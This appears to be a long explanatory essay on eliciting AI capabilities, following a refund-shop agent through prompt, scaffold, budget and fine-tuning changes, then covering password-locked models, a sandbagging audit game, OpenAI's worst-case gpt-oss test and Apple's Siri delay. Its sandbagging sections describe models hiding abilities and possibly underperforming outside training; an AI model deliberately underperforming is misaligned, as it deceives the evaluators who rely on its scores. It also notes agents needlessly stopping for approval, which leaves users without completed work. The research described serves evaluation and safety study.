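The shop has ruled out the test as the cause of its 15 remaining failures, but it can't yet conclude that the model lacks the capability. The model works from a prompt that the developers wrote, with tools they chose and a limit on how many steps it may take. A mistake in any of these can make a capable model fail. To find such mistakes, the developers keep the same model, change one part of its setup and run the failed cases again. If improving the instructions or adding missing context turns a failure into a pass, the prompt was at fault. The same method can reveal a missing tool or a step limit that was too low.

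### Changing one thing at a time

The developers can state the refund rules more clearly, add information that the agent lacks (such as the customer's earlier emails), or delete instructions that get in its way. They can also add a tool, raise the limit on steps, or let the agent make several attempts. Making all these changes at once is quicker, and it's a reasonable first step if the team only wants to know whether any of them help. But if the agent then passes, the team won't know which change was responsible, and the shop may keep paying for a bigger computing budget when one clearer sentence would have been enough.

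After failing a ticket, an agent may pass the next run by luck rather than because its setup improved. If it handles a ticket correctly 30% of the time, it will usually fail the first run, and it then has a 30% chance of passing the next one. So the developers should rerun each failed ticket under both the old setup and the new one. Suppose the agent fails all five runs under the old setup and passes four of five under the new one. If the change made no difference, the chance that all four passes would fall under the new setup is 5 in 210, or 2.4%. With three passes, it is 10 in 120, or 8.3%. Across 15 tickets and six changes, a few such results could still be luck, so the developers have to confirm each change on tickets they haven't used.

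### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for doing this in tests of dangerous capabilities. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Testers first give the model the basics, including a command line, room to reason step by step and a way to manage long tasks. They then sort the remaining failures into three kinds:

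- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the task's instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a difficult technical concept, or lose track of information from earlier in a long task.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for one task that may do harm on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but an agent that hurries will make more mistakes elsewhere.

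METR gives some tests for telling spurious failures from real ones. A bad habit is spurious if it keeps recurring in the same direction and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. A prompt can correct an agent that always assumes its tasks are easy, but an agent whose estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low may lack the ability to judge difficulty. A failure caused by a missing fact is spurious only if the same text, added to every prompt, would supply the fact. The current date qualifies, but a hint about one particular task doesn't, because it may solve the hard part of that task.

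The testers need two sets of tasks, a development set and a test set. On the development set, they improve the setup until they have dealt with every spurious failure and every other major kind of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, they may stop once they have dealt with the five most important causes. On the test set, they may fix spurious failures and any other kind they decided in advance to fix, but they must count the rest as failures. They also record the reason for each failure so that an outsider can check how they classified it.

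The shop can copy most of this, but it shouldn't count a run with a spurious failure as a success. METR lets testers do so because an attacker could easily fix the fault. An easy fix doesn't help a customer who doesn't get a refund, so the shop has to make the fix and see the case pass.

The sorting depends on judgment. METR acknowledges that testers will overestimate the model if they treat a real failure as spurious, and underestimate it if they make the opposite mistake. Even a failure correctly sorted as "real" may be due to a crude scaffold that nobody has yet worked out how to improve. When METR published the guidelines, it had not run a full evaluation this way or checked that the three kinds behave as it expected. It described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

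### Prompts that suit one model and not the next

A fix that works for one model may be unnecessary or harmful for the next. In 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao et al., 2026) lists it among the methods that substantially improved models' reasoning without further training. Testing the same models by asking only for the answer would have underestimated them. In 2024, METR treated step-by-step reasoning as a minimum for a fair test, and many models now reason before answering without a special prompt.

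Other good prompting advice has gone out of date sooner. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes how the company removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) from its coding scaffold, Claude Code, for models such as Claude Opus 5. The old prompt included a rule against writing code comments by default, because older models often wrote incorrect ones. That rule was wrong for users who wanted comments, and it sometimes conflicted with their instructions. In its place, the new prompt has only an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it.

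Anthropic found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations after the cut. This result shows that the newer models no longer needed most of the old prompt for those tasks, but it does not show that the old prompt had been making them fail. Two members of the Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that the older models still get the full version. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that models of the Opus 4 period benefited from many examples, whereas newer models were more creative than the examples they received.

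According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's own coding evaluations and used 41–66% fewer tokens. OpenAI calls these ranges "directional" because they come from a few internal runs and results may differ on other work. It advises developers to start with a setup that works, remove one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time, and rerun the same evaluation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, old prompts tend to be too long because earlier models needed more help to stay on track, and that help can narrow a newer model's search for a solution.

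OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose the next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intention is unclear, and it supplies wording to prevent this. METR had listed the same behavior as a spurious failure in 2024. A tester who didn't know this could easily record half-finished tasks as evidence that the model can't do long ones.

The refund shop may have the same trouble if it wrote its prompt for an older model. For example, the prompt might tell the agent in three places to ask before issuing a refund. OpenAI warns that with GPT-5.6, repeating such instructions can cause needless requests for approval, and an agent that stops to ask will fail the ticket. The developers should try a much shorter prompt as well as a more detailed one. If they compare two models, they should use the same tickets and graders for both and put similar effort into each model's prompt.

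### What a larger budget adds

The most thorough recent study of computing budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The study tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. In the main experiment, six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026 used the same scaffold on five benchmarks. Results for the other two benchmarks, which tested hacking, came from earlier runs with a similar method and a partly different group of models.

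Each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In one condition the model learned after each answer whether it was right, and in the other it learned only that the scaffold had saved the answer. The scaffold condensed long conversations so that the model could keep working, and allowed up to 999 answers per attempt. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

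McFadyen and colleagues compared the scores at the largest budget that published evaluations typically use with the scores at their own, larger limit:

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
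| TerminalBench (technical jobs) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two smallest gains, on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, support different conclusions. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold, so its tiny gain is good evidence that a longer attempt of this kind doesn't help. The budget for SWE-Bench Pro less than doubled. Some published evaluations of it allow only about 473,000 tokens, and the study's figure leaves out any gain between that budget and 16 million.

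The large gains are also uncertain. Their spread across models was nearly as large as the average gain, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks in this study, so 11.7 points equals about one and a half tasks. But the hacking results also suggest that larger token budgets help. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

Letting models answer repeatedly raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment. The gain from a model's first answer to its best ranged from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points when the model was told which ones were wrong and 9 when it wasn't. A coding agent can often get such feedback by running its program, but the refund agent gets no feedback on a wrong refund until a customer complains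 or an employee checks the accounts.

The study credits a model with the best answer it has given so far, even if it later replaces that answer with a worse one, so the study's curves can never fall as the budget grows. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. A customer gets the agent's final answer, so the shop has to score that one.

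More computing does not always improve accuracy. In an earlier comparison, Kapoor and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of four 2025 models on several benchmarks, and accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues instead kept reasoning effort high and changed the total length of the attempt. A developer who suspects a budget problem should test these two settings separately.

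### Why a flat curve isn't a limit

To decide whether a model has stopped improving, McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, g is the number of points that a tenfold increase would add if the model kept improving at the same rate. They treat growth as weak when g is below one point, so the last doubling must have added less than 0.3 points. A model that scores 60.0% with 5 million tokens and 60.2% with 10 million has a g of about 0.7, so its curve counts as flat. If it scores 61% with 10 million, g is 3.3 and the model is still improving.

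The number of runs limits how well this measure can distinguish slow growth from none. On SWE-Bench Pro, each curve is based on 500 runs, so 0.3 points is only one or two extra successes. On FrontierMath, each curve is based on 60 runs, so one late success adds 1.7 points. A FrontierMath curve can therefore count as flat only if no run succeeds for the first time during the last doubling.

By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the limit, but they had levelled off early on HealthBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network, two models levelled off for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

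Even a truly flat curve covers only one way of using the tokens. When models had no feedback, 92% to 100% of the runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept repeating its answer, so few runs used up their budgets. The model had stopped producing new answers under that scaffold. A larger budget could not change this, but another prompt or tool might.

HealthBench is the clearest case, because spending the tokens differently helped. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget among ten separate attempts instead of using it all on one, the share of tasks on which at least one attempt did well rose from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse than with one long attempt.

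### How much a scaffold can change

According to ARC Prize, the run with the scaffold that let GPT-6 Astra solve almost all of ARC-AGI-3 cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard scaffold. The more successful scaffold both preserved the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations, so the two scores can't show how much each change contributed.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI noticed the problem because the score looked oddly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Changing two settings then tripled the score. Under METR's guidelines, a tester could reasonably have classified the original result as a real failure, because the guidelines list trouble using earlier information as an example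 of one.

ARC Prize defended its official scores by arguing that a standard setup, without company-specific settings, allows a fair comparison between models. That is a good reason for a leaderboard to use a standard setup but a poor one for a developer, whose customers will use whatever setup the developer builds.

A scaffold can also take over part of the task. Qian and colleagues asked stronger models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without training it further. The tasks were four sets of questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 49% with a plain prompt. All 57 scaffolds improved on this, with an average of 76% and a best result of 91%. The larger GPT-5.4 averaged 62% with the plain prompt, so the average scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model did. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68% with scaffolds it wrote itself.

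Some of these gains came from removing spurious failures. For example, every scaffold enforced the answer format, so the model no longer lost marks for badly formed replies. Other gains came from ordinary code that did the reasoning in the model's place. The questions in the BigToM set mostly depend on whether a character saw something change, and several scaffolds answered them almost perfectly by applying fixed rules. On the MuMA-ToM set, the model nearly always produced the answer itself, yet the scaffolds written by GPT-5.5 still raised its average score from 47% to 86%.

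It would be misleading to call the BigToM result a hidden ability of GPT-5.4-mini. For a product, it matters less whether the ability comes from the model or from the code around it. If the refund agent miscalculates the 30-day limit, the shop can have ordinary code count the days, and the customer will still get the right refund as long as the code is correct. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds relying on rules written in code gave the least consistent results, because one mistake in a rule could lower a score by tens of points.

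A scaffold that helps a weak model may get in the way of a stronger one. Gemini-3.5-flash's average score rose from 76% with a plain prompt to 87% with scaffolds, but its score fell on two of the four question sets. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar mismatch in web-browsing tests, where Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI models with another. They also found that scaffolds built for a particular benchmark outperformed a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a programming benchmark. The shop shouldn't reject a model after trying it only in a general-purpose scaffold or one it tuned for a different model.

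### When the refund shop can stop

Before the shop starts work on its 15 failures, it limits the model to one minute per reply and 40 cents' worth of computing per ticket. This rules out some methods even if they work. GPT-5.6 has a "pro mode" that does more work on a difficult request, but it costs more and takes longer. If pro mode settled every ticket at two dollars each, the shop would learn that the job is too expensive at present, not that the model can't do it. Letting the model make ten attempts and having an employee choose the best one wouldn't count either, because choosing the right refund is the job the shop wants to hand over.

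The shop then divides its tickets. The developers have read all 50 of the original ones, so they can use those only for practice. They set aside another 100 to check their progress, without reading the conversations, and seal 50 more until the end.

On the practice tickets, clearer instructions fix three of the 15 failures, and a tool that looks up the delivery date fixes another three. Deleting the repeated instructions to ask for approval fixes two. Giving the agent the customer's earlier emails fixes one, and a larger computing budget fixes another. No single change fixes the other five, but one of them passes when the agent has both the clearer instructions and the delivery date tool, so it is worth trying the useful changes together at the end. The developers also rerun the 35 tickets that passed earlier, and all of them still pass. The agent now passes 46 of the 50 practice tickets,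 and its score on the 100 check tickets rises from 71 to 88.

The developers can stop when they have tried several independent methods, the score on the check tickets has stopped rising, and most of the remaining errors are of one kind.

The developers try three approaches that have little in common, because ten rewordings of one instruction would probably all fail for the same reason and so wouldn't count as ten independent methods. They make the agent write down the customer's request and confirm it before deciding. They add a second model that reviews each refund before the agent issues it. They also ask a stronger model to write a scaffold from scratch. The scores on the check tickets are 88, 87 and 89.

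These differences are too small to mean anything, because at this level chance alone moves a score on 100 tickets by about three points in either direction. Counting the individual tickets that change is more informative. If a method fixes three and breaks two, it has probably done nothing. If it fixes five and breaks none, the developers should keep going, because chance alone would produce such a one-sided result only about 3% of the time.

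In nearly all of the 11 or so remaining failures, a customer names one item and later corrects it to another, but the agent refunds the first. This may be a real limit, but METR's guidelines treat a mistake that keeps recurring in the same direction as a sign of a spurious failure, which one good fix might remove. The developers tried three different methods to fix this error and none worked, which makes a real limit more likely. If each of the 11 failures had a different cause, METR's rule would let the shop stop after the five most important causes, but small repairs might still add up to the missing points.

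All this work risks fitting the prompt to the test. Suppose the developers try 20 prompts, each of which really handles 88% of tickets, on the same 50 tickets. If the results were independent, there would be a 65% chance that at least one prompt scored 48 or more by luck and appeared to reach the required level. The real chance would be lower, since different prompts tend to fail on the same hard tickets, but the best of many scores is still likely to overstate the agent's ability. Worse, test cases can end up in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their results for one τ-bench scaffold because its worked examples included tasks from the benchmark itself.

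Fresh cases protect against both problems, and a modest number can be enough. In a study by Qian and colleagues, the models that wrote scaffolds could see only 5% of the questions and tested their scaffolds on those questions about five times. Their best scores on those questions were on average only two points higher than their final scores. The number of tests was almost unrelated to the final result, so the quality of the ideas mattered more than how often a model tested them.

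When the shop opens the sealed tickets, the agent passes 44 of 50. This is close to its practice score, so there is no sign of serious overfitting, and by the earlier calculation it is low enough to conclude that the agent's true rate is below 95%. At this point, METR asks testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. They don't have to rule out that another team could try 100 ideas and find one that works, but METR suggests letting another team try. The shop gives the setup and the six failed conversations to a colleague who had no part in the work, with a week to look for improvements. If the colleague finds nothing that helps within the limits on time and cost, the developers stop changing the prompt and the scaffold.

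## What further training reveals about a missing capability

The shop has stopped changing the prompt and the scaffold, but it hasn't tried changing the model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make good answers more likely, using examples of the task, usually requests paired with good answers. The developers need good examples, but they don't need to think of a prompt that works.

If training on a few examples restores performance, the model probably had the ability already, because so few examples could hardly teach a whole skill. If a lot of training on good examples makes no difference, it is more likely that the model lacks the ability. Researchers have studied exceptions to both inferences by building models with known hidden abilities.

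### Models with a known hidden ability

When a model fails an ordinary test, nobody knows how well it could have done, or how much ability an elicitation method missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by using models that did well only when the prompt contained a password. They measured the models' ability with the password, then tried to elicit it without the password.

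On programming and mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

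Poor demonstrations gave worse results no matter how many the researchers used. When a weaker model supplied the demonstrations, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed far below its own hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem affects any developer whose demonstrations come from people less skilled than the model.

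The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations because it rewards the model's own correct attempts. It often worked, but it failed when the model almost never produced a correct attempt. Failure after reinforcement learning is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability than failure after training on good demonstrations.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) used similar models to compare several methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that in that study prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code, and steering failed. Steering nudges the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, in a chosen direction without changing its parameters.

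In August 2026, Le and colleagues showed that a different change to the activations can work as well as fine-tuning. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the model, and v a direction (of length one) that separates its good performance from its underperformance. They replace h with

h − (h·v)v + tv.

This replaces the component of h along v with t, the value found when the model performs properly. On 11 password-locked models answering multiple-choice questions, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, while fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. In the model examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until the value along v crossed a threshold and then jumped, which would explain why a nudge often had no effect.

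The method needs a few examples of the model performing properly, and an auditor may not have any. When Le and colleagues worked without the password, they recovered only about 28%. They also needed access to the model's internals, which a company that pays to use a model over the internet doesn't have.

Le and colleagues also found a clear exception to the rule that failed training indicates a real limit. They tested models with an extra defense designed to resist elicitation. With the password, these models performed almost as well as before, so they still had the ability, but fine-tuning without the password recovered no more than 19% of the gap.

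### An audit with false alarms

Password-locked models also serve as stand-ins for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two that hid some of their ability and three that were honest. The other team, the auditors, had to tell them apart.

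The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without being able to train the models, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared one that was sandbagging. They relied heavily on trying different prompts, but many prompts raised the honest models' scores at least as much as the sandbagging models' scores. One honest model was a copy of the auditors' trusted comparison model with added layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

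They then had 80 more hours to train the models. They trained four of the five on single correct demonstrations of a task and measured how much the scores rose. This exposed the sandbagging model they had cleared earlier. After the contest, the researchers confirmed that one demonstration of the right task restored both sandbagging models to full performance.

Even so, the auditors classified only two of the five models correctly. They didn't have time to train the fifth model, which was honest, or to cover every task. Honest models also sometimes improved with training, and one gained ten points on difficult science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could succeed by repeating the demonstrated moves. One of the sandbagging models gained about 35 points on hacking challenges, although the password raised its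 score by only 13, so the gain overstated how much it had been hiding.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, not as a reliable way to detect it. Removing it is enough for an inability finding, which depends on the best performance testers can get rather than on why the earlier score was low. But the training has to cover the task in question. The model that underperformed on only one kind of task did not improve on it when the researchers trained it on others.

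The contest involved too few models to estimate an error rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. Such a model might perform well during training but continue to underperform elsewhere.

### Revealing a skill or teaching one

The tic-tac-toe result illustrates the main objection to using fine-tuning as a test. If a model succeeds after training, the training may have taught it the skill, in which case the original finding of inability was correct.

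In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that whether training revealed an ability or created one depends on whether the original model could have produced the right answer within a realistic budget. They argue that an improved score can't settle this, and neither can showing that the model could have produced the answer at all, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. If the right answer already appeared once in 200 attempts, training that makes it common has revealed an ability. If the answer depended on information the model lacked, or on a long series of very unlikely steps, the training has probably created one.

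A very large gain can still come from revealing. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(D/β),

where D is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one and β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A correct answer that was 1,000 times rarer than the usual wrong one would become 22 times as common. If those were the only two answers, the model's score would rise from 0.1% to about 96%, although it had always been able to give the correct one.

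Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model had to learn. Before training on each example, the tester records the model's loss, which measures in bits how unexpected the right answer was. The excess description length is

(sum of these losses over n examples) − n × (the trained model's average loss on new examples).

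Suppose two models each train on 100 examples, and each model's loss falls from 4 bits to 0.5. The first model reaches 0.5 after one example, so its loss above 0.5, summed over all the examples, is 3.5 bits. The second improves steadily throughout training, so its sum is about 175 bits. The second model absorbed 50 times as much information, even though the two models' scores before and after training could be identical.

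One example can be enough when the model can already respond in several ways and needs to be shown which one the tester wants. For instance, "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem". *Bits That Count* reports from experiments on several families of models that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. Similarly, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

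A model can also improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring the answer without the words around it.

### Controls for teaching

Testers can use very few examples so that training is less likely to teach the model the ability, but they then risk missing an ability that takes more examples to bring out. A better control is to train on some tasks and test on others that the training couldn't have taught. Deeb and Roger (2024) used this control in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to check methods meant to delete knowledge from a model. They retrained the model on some of the supposedly deleted facts and tested it on the rest, choosing facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Accuracy on the untaught facts returned to at least 88% of its original level,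 so most of that knowledge must still have been in the model.

Skills are harder to separate than facts, because practice on one problem may teach a method that solves the next. Testers can give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the skill. If it improves as much as the tested model on the new tasks, the training probably taught the skill. The comparison works best when the two models are otherwise similar, because a much weaker model might fail to learn what the training would teach a stronger one.

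How quickly a model learns is another clue to whether it lacked a capability before training. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained a small Llama model to recall the official code numbers of 800 medical terms. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if it gave the right number at least once in 50 attempts before training. The model learned the numbers for these terms after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, compared with 11.4 for the others.

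But after 20 passes, the model had also learned about 70% of the numbers for which it had shown no latent knowledge, so success after long training is poor evidence that a model already had the ability. In a separate test on gene terms, after training on one set of code numbers, the model got right only 5.8% of the numbers it had previously got wrong in another set. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no natural cutoff in learning speed between hidden and absent knowledge, so a tester needs a comparison model here too.

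When further training fails to bring out a capability, evaluators need a positive control to show that the same procedure can bring out an ability that is there. Password-locked models can serve as this control, though a procedure that unlocks them may still miss an ability hidden in some other way.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so tests of the released version may understate the danger. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests,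 then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

OpenAI compared the further-trained versions of gpt-oss with other companies' open-weight models and with its own o3, which it had already placed below its "High" danger level. In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. The retrained model still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, but about as well on a set of outside tests. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the extra training.

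In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. No model, including o3, succeeded on simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release it.

This is much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, because that model scored zero on one biology test by refusing to answer. But the argument assumes that OpenAI's verdict on o3 is right. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple scaffolds. Many of the cybersecurity failures came from habits such as wasting time on slow commands, or giving up early and guessing. Some of these would count as spurious failures under METR's guidelines, so a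 better scaffold might have raised the scores even though more training didn't. The comparison with other open-weight models is safer, because OpenAI gave those models no extra training and so probably underestimated them.

### What the refund shop needs to know

It matters to a safety team whether training revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, because a hidden ability may be easy for an attacker to bring out. The refund shop would do the training itself, so it needs to know whether the trained agent reaches 95% and how much the training costs. Where the skill came from makes no difference to a customer who gets the right refund. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, the trained copy is a different model, but the shop can launch whichever one works.

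The distinction still helps the shop plan its spending. The agent continues to fail on tickets in which a customer corrects the order. The developers can train it on 16 of these tickets, then on 64, then on 256, and see how the score changes. If 16 are enough, the ability was probably present and the repair is cheap. If the score rises slowly with each larger set, they can estimate how many more examples they would need. If the score doesn't change, they should check the examples and the training procedure before attributing the failure to the model.

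The cost includes the time staff spend writing examples, and the shop may have to pay again when it changes models. Suppose the trained agent costs 25 cents per ticket to run, and preparing and training it costs $3,000. The total comes to 55 cents per ticket over 10,000 tickets, which is above the shop's limit of 40 cents, but only 31 cents per ticket over 50,000.

Training can also make a model worse at things it could already do. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that their model began to get some answers wrong that it had previously got right, more often when those answers weren't part of the training. The developers should therefore include ordinary refunds among the training examples and rerun the tickets that the agent used to pass.

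Suppose training on 16 examples changes nothing. With 256, the agent handles more of the corrected orders but starts to make mistakes on some simple ones, and mixing ordinary refunds into the training data prevents only some of these mistakes. The developers choose the best version using their old check tickets and test it once on 100 new ones, of which it passes 90. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% would pass 90 or fewer only 2.8% of the time, so the shop concludes that the agent still falls short, even with the most training it is willing to pay for.

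## Waiting for the capability or building before it exists

The refund shop can now leave refunds to its staff and try again when a better model comes out, or it can keep building the product, betting that a later model will make it good enough to launch. Two products illustrate this choice. Apple advertised a new version of Siri, its assistant, before it worked reliably, then held it back for further work. Anthropic released Claude Code while its creator was still writing most of his code by hand.

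### The Siri delay

In June 2024, Apple previewed a version of Siri that would draw on a user's personal information, understand what was on the screen and do more inside apps. In Apple's example, Siri found details of a user's mother's flight and lunch reservation in the user's email and messages. Apple promoted these features in presentations, on its website and in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey (MacRumors, *Siri Settlement Approved*, 2026). Apple said they would be available within a year. Bloomberg reported that the technology was only a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it in fall 2024 (cited in Nover, *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises*).

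Apple postponed the features in March 2025. At an internal meeting, its Siri chief told staff that they worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Mark Gurman of Bloomberg reported this from leaked details, and Willison (2025) quotes his report in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*. The range is given without the number of trials or the grading rule, but Apple hardly needed a precise measurement. If each request succeeds independently 80% of the time, the chance that five requests all succeed is 33%, and at two-thirds it is 13%.

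That June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said the first architecture Apple developed for the features was too limited to reach the quality customers expected, according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Personalized Siri Features Have Still Yet to Launch*. Apple therefore decided to move Siri entirely to a second architecture, which it had already been planning. By this account, Apple had found that one setup failed, which is a much narrower finding than showing that no setup would work. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, confirmed that the new target was 2026.

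Apple (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, on June 8, 2026, and gives its release date as September 14, 27 months after the first preview. MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026) identifies it as the assistant Apple previewed in 2024 and notes that Apple would still call the launch version a beta. Apple used Gemini models from Google, a competitor, in training the algorithms behind Siri AI, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). Since Apple changed both the architecture and its training method, outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

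Early reviews were favorable but restrained. Wirth (2026), in *We Tried The New Siri Beta*, thought Siri was finally catching up with the promises of 2024, and the headline of Smith's *iOS 27 preview* (2026) called it "practical but plain". Such impressions can't show whether the new Siri succeeds 85% or 99% of the time, so it isn't clear how high Apple's bar was.

Meanwhile, customers in the United States and Canada had sued Apple. The plaintiffs in the main American case said that Apple had promoted capabilities that "did not exist at the time, do not exist now". AFP's *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims* (2026) reports that the US advertising watchdog also concluded that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now". In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to people in the United States who had bought an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 model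 between June 10, 2024 and March 29, 2025.

Each claim is worth $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at about 36 million. If all of them claimed, each would get only about $7, so the higher payments depend on most owners not claiming. A judge gave preliminary approval in July. The court has set the final approval hearing for February 24, 2027, according to MacRumors (2026). The settlement does not end all of Apple's legal exposure over Siri, according to The Next Web.

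### The argument for waiting

At the March 2025 meeting, Apple's Siri chief argued for waiting because the features were "not quite ready to go to the general public" and more work would give users "something they can really count on". The chief said competitors might have launched them in that state or worse. Willison agreed that a failure rate between a fifth and a third was unacceptable for a consumer product of this kind.

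The argument is strongest when users can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Someone who asks Siri when their mother's plane lands wants to avoid searching their email. If Siri is wrong one time in five, they have to search anyway or risk arriving at the airport at the wrong time. After a few such mistakes they will probably stop asking, even for things Siri does well, and Apple will have to win them back with a later version.

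The plaintiffs in the lawsuits objected to Apple's advertising, which they said had persuaded people to buy phones. Customers could not have made that complaint if Apple had built the same prototype in private. The Siri case is therefore good evidence against promising a capability by a certain date, but weak evidence against starting to build before the capability exists. Apple did start early, and its mistake was to treat a feature that might not work as finished.

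The case also doesn't show what harm Apple avoided by waiting. Apple held the features back for another 18 months after announcing the delay, and nobody knows how customers would have reacted to an assistant that worked 80% of the time and was openly labeled experimental.

### How Claude Code began

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described its origin in two podcast interviews in early 2026, one with the startup investor Y Combinator and the other, *Head of Claude Code*, for Lenny's Newsletter. Versolexis's transcripts of both are automatic, so some of the wording may be slightly wrong.

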